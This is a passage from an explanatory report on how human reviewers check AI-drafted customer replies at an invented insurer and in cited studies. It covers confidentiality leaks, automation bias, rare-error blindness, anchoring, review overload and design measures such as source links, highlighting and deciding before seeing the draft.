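Osterman Research points to two causes of these errors: the pace of office work and type-ahead addressing, in which email software suggests a full address after the first few letters. A tool that replies directly to the sender avoids type-ahead mistakes. If staff have to copy the text into a new email, as they do at the Department for Education, they can still pick the wrong suggested address.

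### Why another customer's details can look right

A handler can stop another customer's details from going out only by recognising that they belong to someone else. Suppose the tool misreads a policyholder's policy number and opens the file of a man whose kitchen, like hers, flooded this spring. The draft tells her that a surveyor will visit on Tuesday and that the insurer will prioritise her claim because someone in her household uses oxygen.

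The sentence is considerate and plausible. Every fact in it is true of a real customer and was recorded by the insurer's own staff, so it contains no strange format or impossible date to make the handler suspicious. If the handler's screen shows the file the tool retrieved, the draft will match it. The policyholder's message doesn't mention oxygen, but she could have told the insurer about it in an earlier call. The handler can be sure only by noticing that the retrieved file has the wrong name on it or by checking the policyholder's own file for the oxygen.

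If this draft were sent, the policyholder would wait for a surveyor who isn't coming, and the man's medical information would reach a stranger. If the policyholder complained only about the missed visit, the insurer might record an appointment error and never find the leak.

Internal notes are also difficult to catch. They concern the right customer and may be accurate, so comparing the draft with the file will not expose them. If the file contains a note that the fraud team is looking at the plumber's invoice, a draft might give that as the reason for the delay. To catch this, the handler needs to know that the insurer doesn't tell customers about such enquiries while they are under way.

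The customer may also receive more than the draft's text. An attached damage report for a block of flats can name every resident with a claim, so the handler has to open it rather than rely on its file name. Further down the email, the software may have quoted an exchange between two colleagues about what the claim is worth.

### Confidential details in one draft in 150

Gabriel Tse, a paediatrician at Stanford, and colleagues measured how often a model's drafts disclosed confidential information to the wrong reader. They used messages from the online accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. American teenagers can consent to some kinds of care themselves and have privacy rights over the related records. But parents and other carers often write to the clinic on their behalf, so whoever replies has to work out who is asking.

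The researchers gave GPT-4 the messages and a list of health problems, medications and laboratory results from each patient's record. Hu and colleagues write in their review that the test took place outside live clinical work. Two paediatricians assessed the drafts, and a third settled their disagreements.

Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024) reports that carers had written 213 of the 300 messages. GPT-4 recognised 76 per cent of these as coming from a carer and missed about 51. Two of its 300 drafts gave the carer confidential information that the carer had not asked for, so nearly all of the failures to recognise a carer disclosed nothing confidential.

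Two of the 300 drafts (0.67 per cent) disclosed something they should not have. At that rate, 10,000 messages would produce about 67 such drafts. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 8 to 240. Tse told Healio that such disclosures are uncommon but become a major issue for health systems that handle thousands of messages a week.

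The rate for a claims inbox could be much lower, because most of its messages probably come from policyholders. Dividing the two disclosures by the 213 messages known to come from carers gives a rate of 0.94 per cent. If 1,000 of the insurer's monthly messages came from relatives, brokers or other third parties, and the tool disclosed information at the same rate, it would write about nine drafts a month containing a disclosure. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the insurer's files contain different confidential information, so even the adjusted rate is only a rough guide.

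A handler could still stop these drafts. If handlers caught 80 per cent of the 67, about 13 would go out, and at 40 per cent, about 40 would. The study doesn't show which rate is more realistic. Its paediatricians were assessing whether each draft protected the patient's confidentiality, while a handler with a full inbox is mainly trying to answer the customer.

The share of leaks that handlers need to catch depends on how often the insurer's staff leaked data before the tool arrived. Suppose staff had disclosed confidential information to the wrong person in 5 of every 10,000 messages. If 67 of every 10,000 drafts from the tool contained such a leak, and handlers introduced none of their own, they would have to catch about 93 per cent of the tool's leaks to keep the overall rate at its old level.

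### Controls that don't depend on attention

To prevent leaks that happen before review, the insurer has to restrict what the tool can collect, open and keep. These restrictions can also prevent some leaks that a handler might miss in the draft.

**Minimal data access** is the most useful of the controls because one restriction prevents leaks at several later points. A reply about the kitchen requires the policyholder's name, her cover, the excess and a few dates. If the insurer's software leaves her bank details and medical notes out of the prompt, they cannot reach the supplier, the prompt log or the draft. The Crown Prosecution Service says its tool accesses only the minimum personal data it needs. In Tse's study, a model without the patient's medication list could not have disclosed a prescription from it.

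The drawback is that the model also cannot answer questions about data it doesn't have. An insurer could therefore set the permitted fields for each type of message, so that the model receives payment details only when a customer asks about a payment.

**Separation of customer records.** The software should open only one customer's file, block searches across the others, and check more than the policy number when choosing that file. Suppose the tool misreads the number in 100 of the 10,000 messages, and half of the wrong numbers belong to other customers. If the number alone opens a file, the tool puts a stranger's details into 50 prompts a month. If the surname must also match, and one in 200 of those surnames matches by chance, this happens about once every four months. The rate would be higher if relatives often bought policies together and received neighbouring numbers.

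The library of approved wording needs the same protection. If an insurer fills it with good replies from past cases without first removing the customers' details, the tool could retrieve those details for anyone with a similar question.

A contract can limit who at the supplier may read the messages, how long the supplier keeps them and whether it may train models on them. The Crown Prosecution Service's contracts with NTT Data, which helped to build its tool, govern access to internal data. Suppliers' staff undergo security clearance checks, and NTT Data's employees use secure devices with their own logins. Such terms give the supplier a strong reason to protect the data and give the customer a remedy if the supplier fails to do so. But they are a poor substitute for sending less data, because the customer usually cannot verify that nobody made a copy.

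Deleting prompts and drafts sooner reduces how much an intruder can find in the insurer's logs. The logs hold the text of about 120,000 messages if the insurer keeps full prompts and drafts for a year, but about 10,000 if it deletes them after 30 days. An insurer that deleted data once a letter was final, as the Crown Prosecution Service does, would also need a time limit for drafts that nobody finishes.

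Deleting too much makes errors harder to investigate. The policyholder whose claim the insurer wrongly refused over the dishwasher date might not complain for three months. To trace that mistake, the insurer needs the extracted date, the handler's decision and a reference to the original message in the claim file. It can keep these and still delete the full prompt.

The software can lock the recipient field, filling in the address from a verified customer record and preventing the handler from typing another. This removes type-ahead errors, but an error in the record will then affect every message until someone corrects it. With the former husband's address on file, every letter would go to him. The insurer should also be careful about using AI to extract the address, because the Foreign Office's model often missed senders' details.

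A message sent to the correct address can still reach the wrong reader. *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access* (Liang, Vedak and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that guardians directly access 64 to 76 per cent of adolescents' accounts, so a reply to a teenager's own account could reach a parent. An insurer has the same problem with couples who share an email address, particularly after they separate.

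Stanford's children's hospital has responded by checking the content as well as the account. According to Healthcare IT News' *Stanford uses AI to navigate health information sharing with teens*, one system flags clinicians' notes that mention care a teenager consented to alone, such as contraception, and another looks for signs that a guardian is using the teenager's account. An insurer could use a simpler check that blocks any draft or attachment containing a policy number, postcode or email address that isn't in the recipient's file. It would not catch the sentence about oxygen, which doesn't identify the other customer.

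Technical controls can fail unnoticed too, as the confidentiality labels did in Copilot. The insurer can test for this by putting an invented customer's file in a restricted folder and asking the tool about it. If the tool can answer, the restriction isn't working.

### Every reviewer is another reader

Human review also exposes the data to more people. One handler per message adds little exposure, since an employee would have read the message and written the reply anyway, but each further check adds more. At the Crown Prosecution Service, a letter can pass through an author, a reviewer and an approver. T-Tech's quality evaluators read about 12,000 customer chats in a 30-day month.

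If the invented insurer gave every message to a second handler, employees would open customers' files an extra 10,000 times a month. The extra access may be worthwhile if the second handler works from the original messages, but is much harder to justify if both handlers rely on the same extracted fields.

The insurer can limit the exposure by hiding information a reviewer doesn't need and recording who opens each file. It can easily hide the policyholder's bank details from someone checking a refusal, but her original message has to stay visible because the reviewer needs it to check the date of loss.

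## Why does checking weaken in daily use?

An insurer that measures its handlers' catch rate in the tool's first month cannot assume the rate will last. Handlers get used to the tool, errors become rarer, managers raise targets, and the insurer gives the tool harder letters to write. Each of these changes can lower the catch rate even if no one decides to check less carefully, and most of them happen because the tool is working well.

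### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence.

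Suppose a handler at the invented insurer answers the phone between drafts. A caller needs an answer immediately, while approving a draft takes only a click, so the handler concentrates on the call. The handler makes an error of omission by not looking for the tenth stolen item because the tool flagged nothing missing. The handler makes an error of commission by approving the refusal letter even though the customer's own account of the flood is open on the screen.

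Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Teams were susceptible too, so a second handler can also be affected. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green (2021) reads the same research slightly more hopefully, accepting that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but not eliminate it. He also cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

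The insurer can look for complacency in the software's log. If handlers open the customer's message for 90 per cent of drafts on quiet mornings but only 50 per cent when they are also answering calls, the calls are distracting them from checking.

### Errors too rare to expect

A handler who weighs wasted time against missed errors will object less readily as errors become rarer. Experiments suggest the effect can be large. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a target in a long series of displays. People missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

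Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the same happens to experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Cancer still made up only about 1 per cent of all cases, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed only 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

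More caution about objecting probably explains only part of the difference in misses. In the standard signal detection model, a change in caution that lowered false alarms from 27 to 20 per cent, as happened here, would have raised misses from 12 to about 17 per cent, but the actual rate was 30 per cent. The estimate is rough because the fall in false alarms could be due to chance. But it fits the newer explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that people disengage more often when there is seldom anything to find. Unlike a handler who has read the customer's message but is cautious about objecting, one whose mind has wandered may not have taken it in.

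The two readings also differed in setting, because the radiologists knew that the later one was an experiment and that no patient depended on it. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder for patients they believe are real. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers among others affected, and describes the effect as particularly hard to reduce.

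Rare kinds of error may be especially easy to miss, even when errors in general are not rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 types of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. At the insurer, 0.15 per cent of messages is 15 a month. If ten handlers share the work, each will see one or two drafts a month with an error that rare, such as including another customer's medical details.

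Comparing two dates is a different task from looking for an object in an image. A handler who finds the date of loss in every message and compares it with the extracted field follows the same steps however rare errors are. Rare errors probably weaken checking more when handlers read the draft to see whether anything looks wrong. A mismatch between complaints and corrections is a warning sign. For example, if customers reported six wrong dates last quarter and handlers corrected none, handlers have probably stopped looking for them.

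### Anchored by a fluent draft

A handler can read attentively and still approve a wrong draft, because the draft influences what the handler looks for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this *anchoring*, meaning that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A handler who reads the refusal letter first will check whether 12 January falls before the start of cover. Reading the customer's message first makes the handler work out when the damage happened, and they are then more likely to notice the tool's mistake.

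Good writing weakens checking further. In studies reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues, users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Neither is reliable, since a model can write equally well about a right date and a wrong one. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, in one case even though the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. The refusal letter gives a clear reason for its conclusion, so reviewers may check it less closely than they would a clumsy letter.

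A draft can also narrow what the reviewer considers. Green reports that when judges, law students and members of the public saw an algorithm's risk score in simulated court decisions, they gave more weight to the risk of reoffending or failing to appear, and less to other considerations. Similarly, a handler reviewing a draft that discusses only the dates of cover could check the dates and overlook the customer's question about temporary accommodation.

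Anchoring can affect how a handler judges even the first draft, but the risk grows as handlers lose the habit of reaching their own answer first. The insurer can look for signs of anchoring in what handlers' edits change. If handlers reword hundreds of drafts a month but almost never change a refusal to a payment or a request for more information, they may be improving the wording without questioning the decisions. The tool's decisions may also be right, so this pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is a problem.

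### Thirty minutes of drafting become one

The Department for Education expects its tool to cut the time spent drafting a reply from 30 minutes to one. In those 30 minutes, staff looked through the relevant briefing documents, which run from 20 to 200 pages each, and wrote a reply from what they found. The tool now does both, but a person who checks the reply still needs some of the same facts. To confirm a sentence about school admissions, for example, the checker has to find the passage it came from and read around it.

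The department does not say how staff divided the 30 minutes. If they spent 20 minutes finding facts, and a checker has to repeat half of that search, checking takes 10 minutes. The table shows how different checking times would affect the expected 800 replies a month, which take 400 hours to write by the old method.

| Drafting with the tool | Checking against sources | Total for 800 replies | Saving |
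|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | None | 13 hours | 387 hours |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 80 hours | 320 hours |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 147 hours | 253 hours |
| 1 minute | 20 minutes | 280 hours | 120 hours |

The department could use the tool, spend 10 minutes checking each reply carefully, and still save 63 per cent of the time. But if managers planned staffing around the full 387 hours, staff would have about a minute for each reply, enough to read about 200 words once.

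The invented insurer faces the same choice on a larger scale. Checking 10,000 messages a month takes 167 hours at one minute each and 833 hours at five minutes each. If a handler works about 150 hours a month, the shorter check needs roughly one full-time handler and the longer one needs five or six. If the insurer staffs for one minute when the check takes five, its handlers must either let four-fifths of the messages wait or shorten the check. They have a strong incentive to shorten it, because a manager will see a backlog the same day, while a wrong refusal may take months to be discovered.

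A target for average approval time also discourages handlers from spending longer on refusals, where careful checking helps most. It is therefore a warning sign if handlers approve refusals as quickly as acknowledgements, or if most approval times fall just under the target.

### When output outgrows review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a customer support software company whose output grew quickly. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague can review before it goes into the main version. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

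The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

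Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to the work:

| Human review | Before, per 100 pull requests | After, for the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---:|---:|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company measured success by completed pull requests per engineer, which did not show these changes in review.

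Whether quality suffered is less clear. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The study therefore provides strong evidence that human review became thinner, but little evidence about how many more errors got through.

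Public software projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. When pull requests were written without AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny.

Reviewing customer mail differs from reviewing software changes in several ways. Customers decide how many messages an insurer receives, so drafting replies faster does not bring in more. A handler's load will grow mainly if the insurer cuts staff or extends the tool to more kinds of message. A software company can also reverse a bad change, whereas an insurer cannot recall a letter the customer has read. Approving without comment is the right response to a correct draft, so the number of silent approvals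 does not show how carefully people read.

The flat number of comments per reviewer suggests that a claims manager could track corrections per handler. If each handler's approvals double and the tool is no more accurate than before, corrections should roughly double too. If corrections stay the same, handlers are probably missing a larger share of the errors.

### Losing the skill of writing replies

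In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues restate it, operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on as an automated system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. Green uses Bainbridge's work to describe a related problem, in which organisations adopt automated systems because they outperform people in some respect, then ask the same people to monitor them.

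A handler who writes replies about water damage every day looks up the policy, learns its exclusions and remembers which ones customers dispute. That handler would notice if a draft left out the exclusion for the appliance that leaked. After two years of approving drafts, the same handler may know what a typical reply looks like but no longer remember the exclusion, and a new recruit may never have learned it.

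Evidence from offices is still thin. Fern Halper, an industry analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, sees this happening in call centres, where AI agents do much of the junior work and pass on only the cases they cannot handle. Junior staff then lack the knowledge to resolve those cases. This is her observation rather than a measurement. Mitchell and colleagues review studies from several fields that found weaker critical thinking and vigilance after sustained use of AI. However, theirs is a position paper arguing for a change in design, and none of the evidence they cite for this weakening comes from claims handlers.

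Insurance handlers also have an advantage over many of the operators Bainbridge's argument covers, because they can look up an exclusion they have forgotten. But they must first realise that they need to, and losing the ability to notice that something is missing may be worse than forgetting the exclusion.

When the tool is out of service, a manager can see how much skill staff have kept. If handlers who once wrote a routine reply in 15 minutes now need 40, or have to ask a senior colleague about common exclusions, they are also less able to judge a draft. The Department for Education's plan to fall back on manual drafting relies on staff still knowing how to write replies themselves.

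### From four briefing packs to 400

An organisation usually starts a drafting tool on easy work and extends its use as confidence grows. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the technology services company Cognizant, told TechTarget that his company delegates more to its AI agents as it comes to trust them. But a tool's good performance on easy cases is poor evidence of how it will handle hard ones.

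Suppose the invented insurer first uses the tool to draft 6,000 acknowledgements a month, of which 0.5 per cent contain an error. Handlers see 30 errors among 6,000 drafts and learn to approve quickly. The insurer then adds 1,000 refusals a month, of which 5 per cent are wrong. The tool now makes 80 errors in 7,000 drafts, so almost 99 per cent of its drafts are still correct. But 50 of the 80 errors are in refusals, where they do the most harm, and handlers review refusals with the habit of quick approval they formed on acknowledgements.

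Extending a system also makes its source material harder for staff to know. The Department for Education started with four documents of standard lines and expects to use about 400. At 20 to 200 pages each, the total would grow from at most 800 pages to at least 8,000. Staff can get to know four documents well enough to notice when a reply doesn't sound right. With 400, they will often be checking replies on subjects they have never read about.

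Managers may not notice the change because each addition is small. To see how far the work has moved from what it originally tested, the insurer could list the message types the tool handles, with the date it added each one and the tests it ran first. If the new types are harder, but reviewers approve them about as quickly and correct them about as often as the old ones, that is another warning sign.

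### Does a required check legitimise a poor tool?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He concludes that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. They often accept wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they tend to make the decision worse. American judges, for example, frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

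Green argues that the harm comes from relying on the check anyway. The promise of human oversight reassures policymakers and the public, so agencies can adopt tools they would otherwise have to improve or reject. For instance, the Austrian employment service praised an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive as objective and precise. When the public raised concerns, the service described it as merely a "second opinion" that staff would review.

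The Department for Education comes close to the same reasoning in its assessment of its drafting tool. It rates the risk as low and, under "human reliance risk", refers to the person who checks the output. But over-reliance is a failure by that person, so their presence cannot be the safeguard against it. The department may still be right to call the tool low-risk, because the stakes are much lower than in a criminal court.

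Human oversight can also shift blame onto the person who checks. Green draws on Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 account of how people blame the operator of a complex system for failures that more powerful people shaped. Elish called the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. At the insurer, the handler would take the blame for a wrong refusal, which would protect the executives who chose the tool and set the time target.

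A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows both parts of the argument. Police there used a facial recognition system to identify suspects, and officers were responsible for investigating its matches. They arrested a Black man solely because of a match that Green describes as clearly incorrect. All three companies that produced the system blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief later did the same on national television, saying that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined.

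The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Suppose officers investigated 100 matches, 96 of them wrong, and correctly rejected 90 per cent of the wrong ones. About ten wrong matches would remain with the four right ones, so about seven in ten of the people police then pursued would be the wrong person. The officers could have done better in this case, but even excellent checking could not have made the tool reliable. The people who chose to use it had more influence over the number of mistakes than any one officer. Green objects to more than the tool's inaccuracy, and argues that police should not use facial recognition at all.

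With the invented insurer's old tool, by contrast, catching 80 per cent of errors would leave fewer than 1 per cent of messages wrong. Green's argument is therefore strongest when the tool is poor or nobody has measured the check. Before organisations rely on a human check, he wants them to show that people can carry it out. He does not want them simply to remove it.

### What a named handler can answer for

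People usually defend human review by saying that a named person can stop a harmful message and be held accountable for it. Dan Leiva, who runs a firm that advises executives on AI, told TechTarget that companies need to name the person responsible for a decision and give them the authority to object without being penalised.

Some evidence suggests that a handler can stop harm. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Much of his contrary evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check in advance, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas a claims handler can look up the date of loss. A handler can therefore prevent harm when the original message is available and there is time to read it.

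How carefully handlers check also depends on how much objecting slows them down. If the target is one minute per message and rewriting a bad draft takes 20 minutes, rejecting the draft uses up the time for 20 approvals. Objecting therefore counts against a handler who is judged on output, even if the insurer's policy encourages it.

The claim about accountability is only partly true. Suppose the insurer's log shows that a handler approved the refusal over the flooded kitchen after 40 seconds. The handler could have opened the customer's message and didn't, so it is fair to ask why. But the log may also show that the handler approved 400 messages that day, at a pace a manager had set. If the insurer records only the handler's name, it holds accountable only the person with the least control over the staffing, the tool and the decision to let it draft refusals.

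Green thinks even an effective check would make leaders less accountable, but an organisation can avoid this by also recording leaders' decisions. The Department for Education names a deputy director as the senior responsible owner of its drafting tool, so responsibility does not rest only with the staff who approve the tool's replies. The insurer could similarly record who accepted the tool's error rate, who set the time for each check and who extended the tool to refusals.

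The insurer's response to repeated errors is a better test of accountability than the name in the log. Handlers might approve ten letters with wrong dates and each time get only a reminder to be careful. Parasuraman and Manzey found that this kind of instruction does not prevent automation bias, so the handlers would be taking the blame for a problem that only their managers can fix.

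## What makes checking more reliable?

An insurer that wants a higher catch rate has to change how the work is done. It can give handlers quicker access to the right source, have software reject some errors, or have handlers commit to an answer before they see the tool's. Each of these has drawbacks, and in experiments some have made people worse at spotting errors.

### Links from the draft to the customer's words

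A link from a field or sentence to its source passage makes checking quicker. In *EviStreams* (2026), a tool that extracts data from medical papers, a reviewer can open any value to see the quotation and page it came from. With such a link, a handler could click "12 January" in the refusal letter and read the sentence about the dishwasher. The link has to lead to the customer's message, because a link to the extracted field would only show the same wrong date.

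In experiments, links to the source saved reviewers time, but results differed on whether they helped reviewers find errors. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), a study funded by the insurer Liberty Mutual, had a model write references to data fields where it would normally write numbers. Software then filled in the values and could show readers where each one came from. Sixty people checked summaries of basketball games, some containing a figure from the wrong field. With the links, they took 20 per cent less time and found errors as often as they did without them.

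*HoT* (2025) tested coloured highlights that connect parts of a model's answer to facts in the question. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading problems, from a pool in which half were wrong. Highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds, and students accepted 84 per cent of correct answers, up from 79 per cent. But the share of wrong answers they recognised fell from 72 to 55 per cent.

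The paper estimates that the highlights would still improve overall accuracy, because most real answers are right. By its figures, that holds whenever fewer than about a quarter of answers are wrong. For the invented insurer's old tool, with 400 errors in 10,000 messages, overall accuracy would rise by almost five percentage points, entirely because of fewer false alarms, while escaped errors would rise from about 111 to 181. Results varied widely between students, so these numbers are rough, but they show why an insurer should ask a supplier for the catch rate rather than overall accuracy.

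The two studies may have had different results because their links showed different things. The basketball readers could see that a figure came from the wrong column, while the students saw colours that the model had chosen to match its own reasoning, so a flawed answer could look well supported. Explanations can also raise trust in wrong recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. A link to one sentence about the flood meets that condition more easily than an explanation of why the policy excludes the loss.

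Links can also be wrong. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes asking a language model for the line numbers that supported its answers. For roughly half the answers, those lines were not enough to reproduce the answer, so a reviewer would have had to read the whole document. The legal tool in *From Data Room to Report* (2026) searches the document for each quoted passage and shows reviewers any it cannot find. This exposes invented quotations, but not a genuine quotation about the wrong event.

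The time that links save will improve the catch rate only if handlers spend some of it on more lookups. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. When the researchers told it that 3 per cent of drafts were wrong, although the true rate was 30 per cent, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. The reviewer was a model and each catch rate comes from just 25 drafts, so the results are only suggestive for people. Still, managers would be wise to tell handlers the measured error rate rather than the one the vendor advertises.

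### Highlighting what the tool is unsure about

Highlighting directs attention to the items most likely to be wrong. The best test of it with professionals is *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as altered numbers and negated statements. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16 to 20 per cent more of these errors than translators who did not.

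The highlights did not make the work systematically faster, and most translators said the highlights did not help them find errors. Some called them a distraction because the marked words were often correct. Compared with colleagues who had no highlights, the Italian group edited more than twice as much and the Dutch group about a third less. The study had only three translators per language for each type of highlight, which is too few to explain this difference.

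Results from non-specialists are less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Colouring the uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 per cent, but accuracy stayed at about 65 per cent. People who were shown a level of uncertainty for each step of the model's reasoning opened the source links on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent for people who were shown no uncertainty.

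*SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the text without highlights. Uncertainty estimates based on repeated readings are lowest for errors the model makes every time, and the dishwasher date could easily be one of them. Participants in the design workshops for *EndoExtract* (2026), which extracts data from ultrasound reports, worried that highlights would encourage people to skim critical fields.

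Suppose handlers catch 70 of every 100 errors when nothing is highlighted. The insurer then adds highlights that mark 70 of the 100 errors. If handlers catch 90 per cent of the marked errors and 50 per cent of the unmarked ones, they catch 78. If they almost stop reading unmarked text and catch only 20 per cent of the errors there, they catch 69, one fewer than without highlights.

An insurer can limit this loss by having handlers fully check some unmarked items too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar combination for American food benefits. When the AI flagged a smaller share of errors than the study mainly assumed, 17 jurisdictions met their error target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review of other cases. Without ordinary review, only 21 met the target even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could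 detect, because it could not detect some types.

### Automatic rules and retyping

Software can apply a rule to every message with no lapses from fatigue. If the plumber's invoice lists £480 for labour and £160 for parts, a rule that adds them up will reject an extracted total of £840. Another rule can reject a date of loss later than the date of the message. A third can compare the surname in the message with the name on the policy.

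For the flooded kitchen, the most useful date rule covers a date that is possible but decides the outcome. When the extracted date of loss falls before the start of cover, the software should hold the refusal until a handler has confirmed the date from the customer's message, which is the only source for it. The rule itself cannot establish when the kitchen flooded.

Rules cost little per message, but false alarms take up handlers' time and make them used to dismissing warnings. Suppose the surname rule stops 50 messages a month in which the tool opened a stranger's file, and 300 correct messages because of married names and typing errors. Only one warning in seven would be right. Rules also miss errors that are consistent with everything else, such as a British "04/03" (4 March) that the tool turned into 3 April.

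Double entry can catch some extraction errors if the handler types the date of loss from the customer's message into an empty box. The software must hide the tool's date until the handler has finished; otherwise, the handler can copy it.

Retyping takes too long to use on more than a few fields. At five seconds a field, retyping 20 fields for each of 10,000 messages would take 278 hours a month. Retyping only the date of loss for 1,000 refusals, at 20 seconds each, would take less than six hours. Retyping misses an error when the handler misreads the message in the same way as the tool. As with any double entry, someone other than the handler should resolve mismatches by checking the original message.

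### Deciding before seeing the draft

Asking handlers for their own answer first is meant to prevent anchoring. Researchers call such steps *cognitive forcing functions* because they make people stop and think before accepting a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They received suggestions from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

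In one forcing design, participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

| What participants saw | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
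|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion with a forcing step | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of wrong AI suggestions that people overcame, but people with no AI did much better on the same questions. Across all questions, forcing was not significantly better than explanations alone. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is the best of them.

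People also tended to dislike the designs that protected them most. On the strictest measure, which required participants to identify the right ingredient and choose the best replacement, only those who enjoy demanding thinking improved significantly. An insurer could therefore see a good average result while some of its handlers gained little.

Later tests had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people completed writing tasks with AI help. Some answered questions about the AI's plan for the task before reviewing its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental load. Participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but those questions worked less well. Asking both kinds may have been no better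 than asking one, or even worse. *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment with 373 people in which none of three forcing steps reduced bias in judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

None of these results shows whether a forcing step still works after six months. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment lasted about 15 minutes, while a handler may face the same question dozens of times a day. A tick box marked "I have checked the date" is particularly likely to become routine because a handler can tick it without reading anything. An empty date field is harder to fill in thoughtlessly because a guess will usually cause a mismatch.

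The insurer should ask handlers for their own decision before showing them the draft, on payments as well as refusals. If the software hides the draft only when the tool has written a refusal, handlers will soon learn that a hidden draft means a refusal. If deciding first adds a minute to each of 1,000 payments and 1,000 refusals a month, it will take about 33 extra hours.

### A second approver, or a delay

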